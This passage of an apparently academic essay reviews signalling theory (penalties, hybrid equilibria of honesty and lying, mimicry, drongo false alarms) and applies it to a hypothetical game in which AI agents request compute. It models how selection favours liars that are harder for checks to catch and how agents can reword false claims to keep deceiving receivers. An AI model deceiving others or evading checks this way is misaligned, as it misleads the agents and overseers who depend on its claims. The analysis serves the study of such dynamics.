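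Lachmann and colleagues also argue that honesty should last longer when it is maintained by penalties than when it depends on signals being hard to produce. If a signal is honest because it is hard to produce, selection favours senders that find an easier way to produce it. Senders have no such way to reduce a penalty that others impose, but they can become harder to catch. Suppose that the penalty is 1 and that agents can tell two kinds of lie, one that the check catches 90% of the time and one that it catches 10% of the time. The first loses 0.575 on average and the second gains 0.225. Selection would remove the first kind and spread the second, so fewer lies would be caught and the population would appear to grow more honest. Treating m as fixed hides this possibility, so methodical testing matters, especially when agents can word a claim in many ways.

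Penalties suit language well because they can apply to the meaning of a whole sentence. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man who asks a relative for food using six words: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". If each word had its own cost, "two" would have to cost enough to stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two. That cost would then be too high for anyone who wanted two apples. A fee per token has the same defect, since a request for a large block of compute is about as long as a request for a small one. Penalties can also be limited to harmful falsehoods. A buyer may sue a dealer who overstated a car's fuel economy, but is unlikely to sue one who understated it.

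### An experiment with students

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the theory on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer assigned half the players to be senders and half to be receivers, and half the senders were high quality. A sender earned 1,200 forints if the receiver gave them a resource. The receiver earned the same for giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. Senders chose between two neutral symbols, whose costs depended on the treatment. Each group played three of the nine treatments, for 20 rounds each.

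The treatments varied how much more one symbol, the "high-intensity" signal, cost than the other. In some, both symbols cost the same. In others, the high-intensity signal cost every sender 1,500 forints more. In the condition-dependent treatments, it cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more. In each group, a high-quality sender that used the high-intensity signal paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received 100, depending on the treatment.

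| Treatments | Honest signals | Receivers' choices that followed the signal | Correct choices by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference between symbols | 49.1% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| 1,500 more for every sender | 55.9% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| 1,500 more for low quality, 200 more for high | 71.0% | 66.4% | 58.1% |
| High-quality sender pays 100 | 60.3% | 56.6% | 51.5% |
| High-quality sender pays nothing | 57.0% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
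| High-quality sender receives 100 | 59.4% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The cost differences in the first three rows affected all three measures (p < 0.001), while the payments in the last three had no statistically significant effect on any. In the condition-dependent treatments, high-quality senders had about 97 per cent lower odds of choosing the low-intensity signal than low-quality senders did. Receivers' odds of refusing were about ten times higher after a low-intensity signal than after a high-intensity one. Honesty was still far from complete. By the last rounds, more than 90 per cent of low-quality senders used the low-intensity signal, but only about 65 per cent of high-quality senders used the high-intensity one. Receivers chose correctly only eight percentage points more often than they would have by chance.

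The experiment is good evidence that honesty depends on what a liar stands to lose, but weaker evidence that honest signals can be free. When high-quality senders "received 100" for the high-intensity signal in the condition-dependent treatments, they would have received 300 for the other signal. They gave up 200 forints to send the honest signal in all three of those treatments, so its cost never changed by Hurd's measure, which compares the two displays. The payments also varied over a range of only 200 forints, against a reward of 1,200, so even a real effect of the payment might have been hard to detect.

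The students also leaned towards honesty when it brought them no financial gain. When the high-intensity signal cost everyone 1,500, sending it could only lose them money, yet high-quality senders still used it more than low-quality ones did. The experimenters suggest that switching roles may have given players a reason to make the system work, or that people simply tend to tell the truth. Agents selected for their scores would not necessarily have that tendency.

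### How much of the dispute is about words

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists should abandon Zahavi's idea. They object that he used "handicap" for at least three things: a sexual display that reduces survival, a signal that costs more than it needs to, and a signal that is honest because it is costly. In the first sense, almost any trait with a cost is a handicap. In the third, the idea doesn't explain how the cost would prevent lying. They also reject Zahavi's claim that signals evolve under a special kind of selection that favours waste. They consider Grafen's model an alternative to Zahavi's principle, because its males invest as efficiently as their condition allows.

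The best reply is a preprint by Chisausky and colleagues, which had not been peer reviewed. One of them, Carl Bergstrom, also co-wrote the 2001 paper on free signals. They agree that Zahavi's handicap principle, the claim that all honest signals of this kind must be costly, is false. But they defend what they call the handicap hypothesis, that unequal costs can keep signals honest while honest senders bear a substantial cost. Whether honest senders bear a large cost or almost none depends on how sharply the cost rises near the truth, and they see this as a difference of degree. Their example is the barn swallow, whose long tail streamers attract mates. The best streamer length for flight is intermediate and is greater for better males, but real streamers are somewhat longer than that. Such a bird may well fly better than it would with no streamers but worse than it would with slightly shorter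 ones, so whether its signal is costly depends on which length it is compared with.

Penn and Számadó deny that they are quibbling over words, and they are right about their dispute with Zahavi, who claimed that waste itself makes signals honest. But much of their disagreement with Chisausky and colleagues is about which models should be called "handicap" models. Both sides accept that signals stay honest because of what a liar would lose, and that honest senders may lose little. How often honest senders lose little in nature is an empirical question. To find out what prevents false signals, an experimenter has to make some animals exaggerate their signals and see what happens to them.

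### Changing the cost of lying alone

This view predicts that honesty depends on how much a liar loses, regardless of the costs honest senders bear. An ordinary signal cost still deters lying in the compute game, but only because liars bear it too. If holders grant every request, a liar's net gain is 0.325 minus the signal cost and the expected penalty, m × f. The table assumes that checks never mistake an honest asker for a liar.

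| Signal cost | Expected penalty for a false request | Liar's net gain | Honest asker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.075 | 0.725 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.075 | 0.525 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.075 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.525 |

Liars should decline at the same rate in the first three cases, although the signal costs honest askers nothing in the first and 0.4 in the third. They should spread in the fourth, where the signal cost for honest askers is the same as in the second. If honesty instead rose with the signal cost across the first three cases, the cost would matter beyond its effect on liars, as Zahavi believed.

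A larger penalty also makes liars decline faster. If requests are free and liars start as 10 per cent of askers, their share would take about 46 generations to fall to 1 per cent with an expected penalty of 0.4, and about seven with an expected penalty of 0.8.

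## The view that honesty and lying settle into a stable mixture

Both views described so far imply that false requests will spread in the compute game when holders believe them and making a request lowers the sender's payoff by less than 0.325. Neither view works out how far they will spread, which depends on how holders respond. As liars multiply, holders that refuse requests start to do better than holders that grant them, and once enough holders refuse, lying no longer benefits the liar.

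On a third view, populations settle where these two pressures balance, in a hybrid equilibrium where a request carries some information but isn't fully reliable. Huttegger and Zollman described this equilibrium for the Sidney game in 2010. In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013) argue that it explains partly honest communication at least as plausibly as costly signalling does, and that it doesn't need high signal costs.

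### The cycle that keeps both liars and believers in the population

Suppose that an asker loses 0.1 by making a request and that all askers are honest. A holder then gains 0.10 by granting a request, so granting becomes more common. Once most holders grant requests, an asker that is not in need gains 0.225 by asking, so more askers ask whether or not they are in need. When everyone asks, a request carries no information about need, so refusing becomes more common. When most requests fail, liars waste 0.1 more often than honest askers do, so honest askers spread again and the cycle starts over.

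Kane and Zollman compare this to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. A player that always shows heads will lose to an opponent that notices, so the only equilibrium is a mixture of heads and tails. In the compute game, askers mix asking only when in need with always asking, and holders mix granting requests with never giving. The mixture can consist of agents that each follow a fixed rule or agents that each vary their own behaviour.

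The mixture requires three conditions, all of which hold in the compute game when c is 0.1:

- a > d/k > b, so that the holder wants to help an asker in need but not the others (0.9 > 0.7 > 0.5)
- b > c + kd, so that the signal cost is too low to deter liars (0.5 > 0.275)
- d > k(pa + (1 − p)b), so that a holder with no information keeps its compute (0.35 > 0.31)

The third condition fails if need is common. In the compute game, once more than half of all askers are in need, holders do better by giving to everyone, so nobody has a reason to ask. The signal cost must also be above zero, because otherwise liars lose nothing when holders refuse them.

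### How many askers lie and how many holders believe

In the mixture, granting a request must bring the holder exactly as much as refusing it, or one kind of holder would displace the other. Write x for the share of requests that are true. Granting and refusing are equally good when k(xa + (1 − x)b) = d, which gives

x = (d − kb) / (k(a − b)) = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5

Every asker in need makes a request, so half of all requests can be true only if the number of askers who lie equals the number in need. Askers in need make up 30 per cent of the population and the others 70 per cent, so 0.3/0.7, or about 43 per cent, of the others must lie.

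Lying and staying silent must likewise bring an asker that is not in need the same payoff. If holders grant a share q of requests, a liar gains q(b − kd) on average and loses c, so

q = c / (b − kd) = 0.1 / 0.325 ≈ 0.31

The signal cost, c, appears in the formula for trust but not in the formula for lying. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

| Signal cost | Base rate of need | Askers not in need that ask | Requests that holders grant |
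|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 43% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 43% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 43% | 92% |
| 0.4 (honest equilibrium) | 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 25% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 67% | 31% |

Tripling the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't change the amount of lying. Lying becomes less attractive at first, but holders respond to the drop in lies by believing more requests, which restores the payoff from lying. When the cost passes 0.325, lying falls from 43 per cent to zero, because holders already believe every request and can't offset the higher cost by believing more. A penalty too small to deter lying outright would act like a small increase in the cost. As long as it falls on a liar whether or not the holder gives, it leaves the share of liars unchanged and raises the share of requests granted to (c + mf)/(b − kd), where m is the chance of catching a liar and f is the penalty.

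The base rate has the opposite effect. If more askers are in need, holders can tolerate more lies before they do better by refusing, so a larger share of the other askers lie. Half of all requests are false whatever the base rate, so an experimenter who measured only that share would see no effect. The share does depend on the holder's stakes. If the holder lost 0.40 by giving instead of 0.35, three requests in four would have to be true, and only 14 per cent of askers not in need would lie.

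The courtship game that Shea and colleagues analyse has a mixture of this kind, in which half of the displaying males are of low quality. *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner, 2013) shows that Spence's job market has one too. In Wagner's version, some employers pay according to education and the rest pay everyone the average wage. If the education standard costs less than the honest minimum of 1, all the more productive workers meet it. The share of less productive workers who also meet it equals the share of more productive workers in the population, and the share of employers who trust education equals its cost to a less productive worker. Here too, the level of trust depends on the cost of the signal and the level of lying on the base rate.

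### Who benefits from the mixture

Quanta Magazine (2013) described partial honesty as the solution to two problems with costly honesty. Costs high enough to keep signals honest may leave both sides worse off than if signalling had never evolved, and evolution may not be able to reach the honest equilibrium.

In the compute game, the mixture does not solve the first problem for holders. A holder in the mixture does equally well by granting or refusing a request, so its average payoff is the same as if it refused everyone. It also bears half of the askers' signal costs through relatedness. Six meetings in ten involve a request, so with a signal cost of 0.1 the holder ends up 0.03 worse off than if nobody ever asked. Honest signalling at its lowest possible cost leaves it only about 0.019 worse off.

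A higher cost benefits askers in need. With a cost of 0.1, asking brings them 0.12 on average, while liars only break even. With a cost of 0.3, asking brings those in need 0.37, because holders believe requests three times as often. So a platform that raised the cost of requests without reaching the honesty threshold would help those in need, even though lying would be as common as before.

### Swings around the balance

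The mixture is stable only in a weak sense. Huttegger and Zollman point out that neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, but that the mixture isn't an evolutionarily stable strategy. If one holder believes slightly more requests than the others, it does no worse than they do, so selection doesn't remove it.

Under the replicator dynamics, a population that starts away from the mixture circles around it indefinitely. Suppose the signal cost is 0.1, and at the start 10 per cent of askers are liars and 31 per cent of holders grant requests. The share of liars rises to 81 per cent over roughly 115 generations and then falls, and the population returns to its starting point after about 245. The share of holders who grant requests moves between 13 and 54 per cent. Over a complete cycle, liars still average 43 per cent of askers, and 31 per cent of holders still grant requests on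 average, because a strategy can return to its original share only if its gains and losses have cancelled out. Someone who watched this population for the first 100 generations would see lying increase almost to its peak and might reasonably expect it to take over.

These swings also complicate the prediction that signal cost leaves the amount of lying unchanged. If the cost rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in a balanced population, liars fall from 43 to about 16 per cent within ten generations. They keep falling for about 120 generations, to well under 1 per cent, until holders are trusting enough for lying to be advantageous again. In a population of a few hundred agents, liars would probably die out by then and return only if a new variant happened to lie. The prediction therefore applies to averages over very long periods. A developer who raised the cost and checked after fifty rounds of selection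 would see a large drop in lying.

How long the swings last depends on how agents change. In an earlier version of his paper, Wagner also considered agents that occasionally switch to whichever strategy is currently best. With these agents, the swings die out and the population settles into the mixture.

### Why the mixture evolves more often than costly honesty

The second problem Quanta described was whether evolution can reach an equilibrium. In the games Huttegger and Zollman studied, costly honesty was the only evolutionarily stable strategy, yet populations were more likely to end up pooling. In some cases, fewer than 20 per cent of starting populations became honest. They argue that this weakens the costly-signalling explanation, because a cost that makes honesty stable also makes it hard to evolve.

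Kane and Zollman extended the comparison to 1,000 games in which costly honesty is an equilibrium, with payoffs, costs and base rates drawn at random. They followed 1,000 random starting populations in each game for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, hardly any populations became honest. Honesty evolved most often when the signal cost was close to the lowest that could sustain it. They then drew 1,000 games in which the mixture exists and ran them for 50,000 generations, because change near the mixture is slower. Populations reached the mixture much more often than they had reached honesty in the first set.

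The compute game suggests why. A holder can follow one of four rules: give on request, never give, always give, or give only to askers that stay silent. An asker in need gains by asking only if the holders that give on request outnumber those that give only to silent askers by more than c/0.725 of all holders. With a cost c of 0.4, which is in the honest range, that margin is 55 per cent. If every mix of the four rules is equally likely at the start, fewer than one population in twenty has a margin that large. With a cost of 0.1, the required margin is only 14 per cent, and about one population in three has it. A population in which askers don't gain by asking at the start can still change later, but the signal with the lower cost is much more likely to become established.

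Kane and Zollman found that the mixture seldom evolved when the signal's cost was close to zero, although by the preceding reasoning such a signal should do best. They suggest that the mixture is then too close to the pooling equilibrium in which holders never give. At a cost of 0.01 in the compute game, holders would grant only 3 per cent of requests, and a small disturbance could leave them granting none. By contrast, when Wagner modelled agents that switch to their best option, nearly all of his starting populations reached the mixture at very low cost. Whether a population reaches the mixture at low cost may therefore depend on how its agents learn or evolve.

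These comparisons put each equilibrium in a different set of games. To compare them in the same games, Kane and Zollman gave askers a choice of two signals, one costly enough to keep signalling honest and one not. In most of the 1,000 games they drew, more populations ended in a mixture that used the low-cost signal than in honest use of the high-cost one. Honesty was the more common outcome only when both signals' costs were about as low as they could be. Wagner had earlier made a similar comparison, with the high-cost signal set at 1.025, just above the minimum of 1 needed for honesty. At every cost he tried for the other signal, from 0.2 to 0.9, more starting populations ended in the mixture than in honesty, although many ended up not communicating at all.

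The results are good evidence that the mixture is easier to reach than costly honesty where both are possible. They are weaker evidence of how often either occurs. If a, b, d and k could each take any value between 0 and 1, with a above b, only one game in six would have a holder that wants to help just those in need. If the base rate also varied freely, the first and third conditions for the mixture would both hold in one game in twelve, even without applying the limit on signal cost. But real situations are not random draws, and agents with a shared task may be far more likely to have a reason to help one another.

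The simulations also start with every rule already present. Agents that have never asked one another for anything would begin near pooling, which is where *The Effects of Finite Populations and Selection on the Emergence of Signaling*, by Harrington, Ozisik and Pollack, starts. From there, at least 14 per cent of holders in the compute game would have to be willing to grant requests before a request that cost 0.1 would be worth making. Since nobody asks, selection doesn't act on how holders would respond to a request, so only chance or deliberate design could make them willing.

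Chance could also help costly honesty. In a mixture based on the cheap signal, nobody sends the expensive one, so holders could come to trust it by accident. In the compute game, an asker in need would then gain 0.325 by sending an expensive signal that cost 0.4, compared with 0.12 from the cheap one. Kane and Zollman's model has no mutation or random drift, so this can't happen in it. But they cite later work by Huttegger and Zollman on a similar game, in which mutation made the mixture more important.

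It is also unclear what happens when needs and requests vary by degree, as they do in Godfray's model of begging chicks. Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Cotton (1998) simulated that model in *Instability of signaling resolution models of parent–offspring conflict* and found that populations that started at the honest equilibrium quickly left it. Kane and Zollman say that little is known about whether such models have anything like the mixture of honesty and lying.

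### Learning agents that stopped asking

In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, askers mostly learned to stay silent. This result is consistent with the view, even though no mixture appeared, because the theory predicts none in any of the three settings. The mixture's first condition failed in each, so the holders had no reason to heed a request. In the first setting d/k was 1.6, above a, which was 1. In the other two it was about 0.13 and 0.06, below b, which was 0.9 and 0.25.

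Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also state that the probability of need does not affect their results. That may hold at the two extremes they tested, but between those extremes this probability is the main influence on how much lying the mixture contains.

The way the agents learned also matters. Each agent estimated the value of each action given what both agents had done in the previous round. These estimates did not take the asker's need into account, so an asker whose need changed from round to round could not have learned to ask only when in need. In the main results, agents also gave 90 per cent of the weight to the latest outcome and 10 per cent to everything before it. In the mixture, a liar that gets the compute gains 0.225 and one that doesn't loses 0.1. These gains and losses balance only over many requests, so an agent that gives most weight to its last request would keep switching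 between lying and honesty.

Some of the learned behaviour could also be mistaken for partial trust. In the third setting, holders alternated between giving and keeping in 38.5 per cent of runs, even though giving was always better for them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute this poor learning to the small difference in payoff. An experimenter who saw only that holders gave half the time might conclude that they had reached a hybrid equilibrium.

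So the experiments aren't evidence against the mixture. They show that asking disappears when the holder's best action is the same whatever the asker needs, and the one-in-six calculation above suggests this may be common. They also show that learning agents can fail to find the best action within 500 rounds, even in a simple game.

### Small populations

The replicator dynamics describe populations so large that chance has no effect. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that Catteeuw, Manderick and Han found honest signalling in the Sidney game to be less common in finite populations, and less stable in smaller ones. The compute game gives a reason to expect this, because even when all askers are honest, a holder that grants requests does only 0.03 better per meeting than one that never gives. Luck can easily outweigh such a small advantage in a population of twenty or thirty, and a developer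 who keeps the best of twenty prompts is selecting from a population of that size.

Chance also affects the mixture. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024) simulated individual agents in a signalling game with a hybrid equilibrium. Populations moved towards the mixture where it existed, but fluctuated around the predicted values, often drastically. The predicted proportions may therefore be a poor guide to any single population at a given moment. Chisausky and colleagues suggest that biologists could use these fluctuations to detect such mixtures in nature.

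### Bluffing in animals and people

Adams and Caldwell described the best-known example of bluffing in animals in 1990. Mantis shrimps defend their burrows with powerful limbs. One that has just moulted has a soft shell and can't fight safely, but it may still make the threat display of a hard-shelled animal, and some intruders retreat. True and false threats therefore coexist, as the view predicts.

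Számadó showed in 2000 that honesty and cheating can coexist at equilibrium in a model of animal contests, where cheating is a mixed strategy. Kane and Zollman regard his "cheating" equilibrium as the one most similar to the hybrid equilibrium, because both contain honest and deceptive signallers. *When honesty and cheating pay off* later used simulations to compare how often a related game ended in honesty, cheating or no signalling under different payoffs and starting populations.

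However, bluffing alone is weak evidence for the mixture, since soft-shelled animals might bluff only because intruders have not yet evolved a good response. The mixture view more specifically predicts that how often they bluff depends on the base rate, which here is the share of residents with hard shells. If many residents moulted at the same time, intruders would challenge threats more readily until a smaller share of the soft-shelled animals bluffed.

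A mixture can also be mistaken for honest signalling with errors. To tell them apart, Kane and Zollman suggest looking for variation in how senders signal and in how readily receivers respond. The direction of the errors should also help. In the compute game's mixture, every asker in need makes a request, and only askers who are not in need mislead. Ordinary mistakes would also leave some askers in need silent. The Budapest students mostly erred in that direction when honesty was the equilibrium: high-quality senders failed to use the high-intensity signal much more often than low-quality senders misused it.

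Rubin and colleagues tested the mixture directly with human players in a laboratory game. Számadó and colleagues report that partly informative communication developed when the players' interests conflicted. The comparison group played a game with aligned interests, where signals could be fully informative. This supports the view's basic claim that conflict need not destroy communication, but, as Számadó and colleagues point out, it doesn't show what kept the signals partly honest. The Budapest students were also partly honest, even though their game was designed to make full honesty the equilibrium. An experiment would provide stronger evidence if it changed the signal cost and the base rate separately and let play continue long enough for receivers to adjust their trust.

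## The view that deception pays only while it is rare

In the compute game's mixture, lying stops spreading because holders start to refuse requests. Biologists have studied the same limit for much longer in harmless animals that look like dangerous ones. The scarlet kingsnake of the south-eastern United States has no venom, but its red, yellow and black rings resemble those of the eastern coral snake, whose bite can kill. Predators that avoid coral snakes tend to avoid the kingsnake too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after Henry Walter Bates, who described it in 1862. They call the dangerous species the model and the harmless one the mimic.

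A harmless snake that has the rings of a venomous one gives a false signal. Each additional mimic makes ringed snakes slightly safer to eat on average, so predators gain more by attacking them and the rings give less protection. This is negative frequency dependence, in which a trait adds less to fitness as it becomes more common. On this view, deception can limit itself even when producing the signal doesn't reduce fitness and deceivers aren't punished.

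### When a predator should attack

Suppose that a predator cannot tell mimics from models, and that mimics make up a share m of the animals with the warning signal. The predator gains B by eating a mimic and loses C by attacking a model. On average, an attack brings it

mB − (1 − m)C

which is above zero when

m > C/(B + C)

If attacking a model harms a predator four times as much as eating a mimic benefits it, the predator should leave ringed snakes alone until more than 80 per cent of them are harmless, which is four mimics for every model. In general, a predator should tolerate up to C/B mimics per model, where C is the harm from attacking a model and B is the benefit from eating a mimic. If the model merely tastes bad, and attacking it does only a quarter as much harm as eating a mimic does good, the predator should attack once mimics exceed 20 per cent.

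"Rare" is only roughly right, because when disbelieving an honest signal can kill the receiver, receivers should still believe the signal even if deceivers greatly outnumber honest signallers.

The rule also assumes that the predator has no other prey to catch. If it could spend the same time catching plain prey worth A, it should attack only when m is above (A + C)/(B + C). With A at half of B, the threshold in the example rises from 80 to 90 per cent. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* (Honma, Takakura and Nishida, 2008) reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. When other prey is plentiful, predators don't need to test animals with warning colours, so mimics do much less damage to the signal.

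Mimics should multiply until predators reach their threshold and attack often enough to cancel the advantage of the disguise. Suppose predators attack two in five of the plain animals they notice, and notice bright ones twice as often. A mimic then does better than a plain relative only while predators attack fewer than one in five of the bright animals they notice. According to *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a species can contain both forms if their average fitness becomes equal before the mimics take over.

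In the compute game, refusing a request replaces attacking, and the threshold is the share of false requests in the mixture, which is one-half. The table shows the threshold for different losses to the holder from giving.

| Holder's cost of giving | Loss from refusing an asker in need | Gain from refusing a liar | Share of false requests a holder should tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% |
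| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 60% |
| 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 80% |

In the last row, the limit never takes effect. Only 70 per cent of potential askers are not in need, so false requests cannot exceed that share of the total even if everyone asks. The holder therefore does best to give every time. Deception limits itself only if there are enough potential deceivers to push receivers past their threshold. Mimics can keep multiplying relative to the models they imitate, but the compute game fixes the share of potential askers who are in need.

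### Coral snakes and their imitators

If this account is right, mimicry should fail where the species being mimicked is absent. *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model*, by Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig, reports a test of this. According to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), the researchers made about 1,200 plasticine snakes, some with rings like a kingsnake's and others striped or plain brown. They left them at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas, 22 of which had coral snakes. Tooth marks showed which replicas foxes, coyotes, raccoons and occasionally bears had attacked.

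If predators had ignored the pattern, about a third of the attacks would have been on ringed replicas. According to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, the share in Arizona was about 13 per cent where coral snakes lived and about 50 per cent where they did not. In North Carolina, it was 65 per cent where coral snakes were absent. Where there were no coral snakes, the rings seem to have attracted attacks, perhaps because they are easy to see. According to UT Austin, attacks on ringed replicas rose gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, as coral snakes became rarer. This gradual rise is better evidence for frequency dependence than the difference between sites with and without coral snakes, because that difference would also appear if a few coral snakes could protect any number of mimics.

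*Mimicry on the edge* (Harper and Pfennig, 2007) compared Florida, where coral snakes are common, with North Carolina, at the edge of their range. Museum collections and published records gave an average of 2.61 coral snakes per scarlet kingsnake in Florida counties and 0.43 in North Carolina counties. In North Carolina, predators attacked 21 of 300 replicas. Good copies of a coral snake received an average of 12.5 per cent of the attacks, well below the third expected by chance. Poor copies, which had too much red and too little black, received 40.6 per cent.

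Taken at face value, the North Carolina ratio means that about 70 per cent of ringed snakes there were harmless. By the threshold rule, predators were right to avoid ringed snakes only if the harm from attacking a coral snake was at least 2.3 times the benefit of eating a kingsnake. That is easy to believe, because a coral snake's bite can kill.

Harper and Pfennig conclude that mimics need to be good where their model, the coral snake, is rare, but can be poor where it is common. Their field experiment supports only the first claim. In Florida, where coral snakes are common, predators attacked only nine replicas. The reported averages divide those attacks equally between good and poor copies, with none on the brown replicas, so they don't show that either ring pattern protected a snake there. Better evidence for the second claim comes from real kingsnakes, which resembled coral snakes less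 closely and varied more in Florida than in North Carolina.

Evidence from other snakes is mixed. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) reports an 18-year survey of harmless sea snakes near Nouméa. Each of three colour forms gained recruits in years when it was unusually rare and lost them when it was unusually common. University of Michigan's *Mimicking venomous snakes* reports that ground snakes, one form of which resembles a coral snake, also do best in whichever colour is rare. But rare forms would also do better if predators looked for the most common kind of prey, even if no form deceived them. *The role of sympatry on predator-based selection on coral snake mimicry components* found that birds in a Honduran cloud forest attacked snake replicas most at the two sites with coral snakes. They attacked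 banded or red replicas less than the others at only one of those sites.

### Mimics that outlast their models

Harmless mimics often live where the harmful species they resemble, called the model, is absent. Pfennig and Mullen (2010), in *Mimics without models*, looked at 12 well-known pairs of mimic and model among North American snakes and butterflies. In ten of them, the mimic's range extended beyond the model's, by as much as 1,500 kilometres in one kingsnake. About 60 per cent of the scarlet kingsnake's range has no coral snakes, the venomous snakes it mimics.

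Researchers have suggested several reasons why mimics are found where their model is absent. Mimics may keep arriving from places where the model lives, or the model may have died out locally. Some birds instinctively avoid red, yellow and black rings, and migrating predators may stay wary of a pattern after they leave the model's range. Predators that concentrate on common prey may also overlook a mimic while it is rare. The scarlet kingsnake, which mimics the coral snake, seems to have spread beyond the coral snake's range within the past 10,000 years. Selection there is making it a worse mimic, even though it still interbreeds with better mimics from the south.

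The kingsnakes in the Sandhills of North Carolina are harder for this view to explain. Coral snakes have disappeared from the area, but PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It’s Venomous* reports that the kingsnakes came to resemble them more closely in the following decades. David Pfennig suspects that local predators still inherit a tendency to avoid coral snakes. If so, selection can keep improving a false signal after the honest senders have disappeared.

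The same could happen with evolving agents. Holders that evolved among honest askers would keep granting requests until something changed their rule, and meanwhile liars could become better at imitating honest requests. The rule should take longest to change when misplaced trust does the receiver little harm. A predator that avoids a harmless snake loses one meal, so selection against its caution is weak.

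### A warning signal that evolved among programs

In *From Cues to Signals*, Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014) watched a warning signal and its imitation evolve from scratch in Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with random mutations and compete for resources. Programs that acquired an instruction to attack others became predators. Half of the prey were poisonous from birth, and the other half were safe to eat. Half of the safe prey were potential mimics, meaning that mutation could give them an instruction that changed the type predators saw. A predator that ate poisonous prey lost a set fraction of its stored food.

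The experiment used 30 populations at each level of poison, each run for about 4,200 generations. Predators seldom evolved to avoid poisonous prey when the poison destroyed less than a fifth of their food, but nearly always did above that level. Potential mimics developed a clear preference for looking poisonous only at poison levels of 0.3 and above, when predators had a strong reason to avoid poisonous prey. This fits the threshold rule, since the false signal became more valuable as eating poisonous prey became more harmful.

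Mimicry also weakened the signal but never destroyed it. When Lehmann and colleagues prevented prey from disguising themselves, predators evolved to avoid poisonous prey at lower levels of poison. Even when predators saw through a disguise nine times in ten, some mimics evolved to look poisonous. At the higher poison levels, only about a third as many did so as when the disguise always worked.

The share of mimics that looked poisonous levelled off, which Lehmann and colleagues attribute to negative frequency dependence. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because the share levelled off at every poison level, including those where predators ignored the signal and looking poisonous gave no protection. Mutations that constantly break the disguise could produce the same result. The design also limited mimics to a third of the prey born looking poisonous, so it could not show whether predators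 would stop trusting the signal if mimics became very common. Testing that would require letting mimics and models multiply freely.

### Changing the signal when it stops working

Unlike a kingsnake, whose pattern is fixed for life, an animal that can vary its signal may be able to keep deceiving others even when it does so often. In *Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) found this with fork-tailed drongos in the Kalahari. These birds follow other animals and give genuine alarm calls when they see a predator. They also give false alarms when another animal has found food, then steal the food when that animal flees. Theft provides nearly a quarter of what they eat by weight.

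Each drongo has between 9 and 32 different alarm calls, many of them copied from other species. The researchers played three calls, 20 minutes apart, to 22 pied babblers that had been given food. When the calls were all the same, the babblers resumed feeding sooner after the third. When the third call was different, they stayed away from the food as long as before. Wild drongos exploited this by changing the call in about three-quarters of 151 repeated attempts to rob the same target. They were more likely to change it after a failed attempt, and doing so made success more likely.

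So the babblers' response to one false call carried over only weakly to the next. Because the playbacks stopped at three calls, they don't show how long a drongo could keep deceiving babblers. The researchers suggest that targets might eventually stop responding to a drongo's whole repertoire.

Tufted capuchin monkeys respond to false alarms more broadly, by ignoring most alarms given during competition for food (70.5 per cent in a study by Brandon Wheeler). Low-ranking capuchins give false predator alarms near food that a dominant monkey controls, and sometimes get the food when the dominant monkey runs. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, later tested whether the monkeys could hear which alarms were false. They recorded false alarms at feeding platforms and played them to monkeys that were not competing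 for food. The monkeys ignored only one of 12 false alarms and two of 12 genuine ones. Acoustic analysis could hardly distinguish the two kinds either, once the researchers allowed for differences between individual callers.

So the monkeys seem to judge an alarm by the situation in which they hear it. A capuchin couldn't restore their trust just by changing its call, because the contested food would still be there. During competition for food, the listeners ran away less often but looked around about as often as at other times, which protects them from real predators without making them give up the food.

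Wheeler and Hammerschmidt do not call this a defence against deception, because the monkeys may ignore all signals while competing for food. Not all monkeys behave this way. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* found that golden snub-nosed monkeys gave more apparently deceptive alarms when competition was high, but listeners also responded most often then.

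### Claims that an agent can reword without limit

An agent that writes text can express the same false claim in more ways than any drongo has calls. Whether its deception still becomes less beneficial as it becomes more common depends on what receivers remember. If a receiver remembers only the exact words that deceived it, the agent can keep deceiving it by rewording the claim.

Suppose a holder in the compute game receives 100 requests. Forty are true and use the same standard wording. The other 60 are false, and each is worded differently. The result depends on how the holder groups the requests.

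| What the holder remembers | What it does | Its gain compared with refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each wording separately, trusting any that has not yet deceived it | Grants all 100 | −2 |
| All requests for compute together | Refuses all 100, since 60% are false | 0 |
| Familiar and unfamiliar wordings as two groups | Grants the 40 standard requests | 4 |

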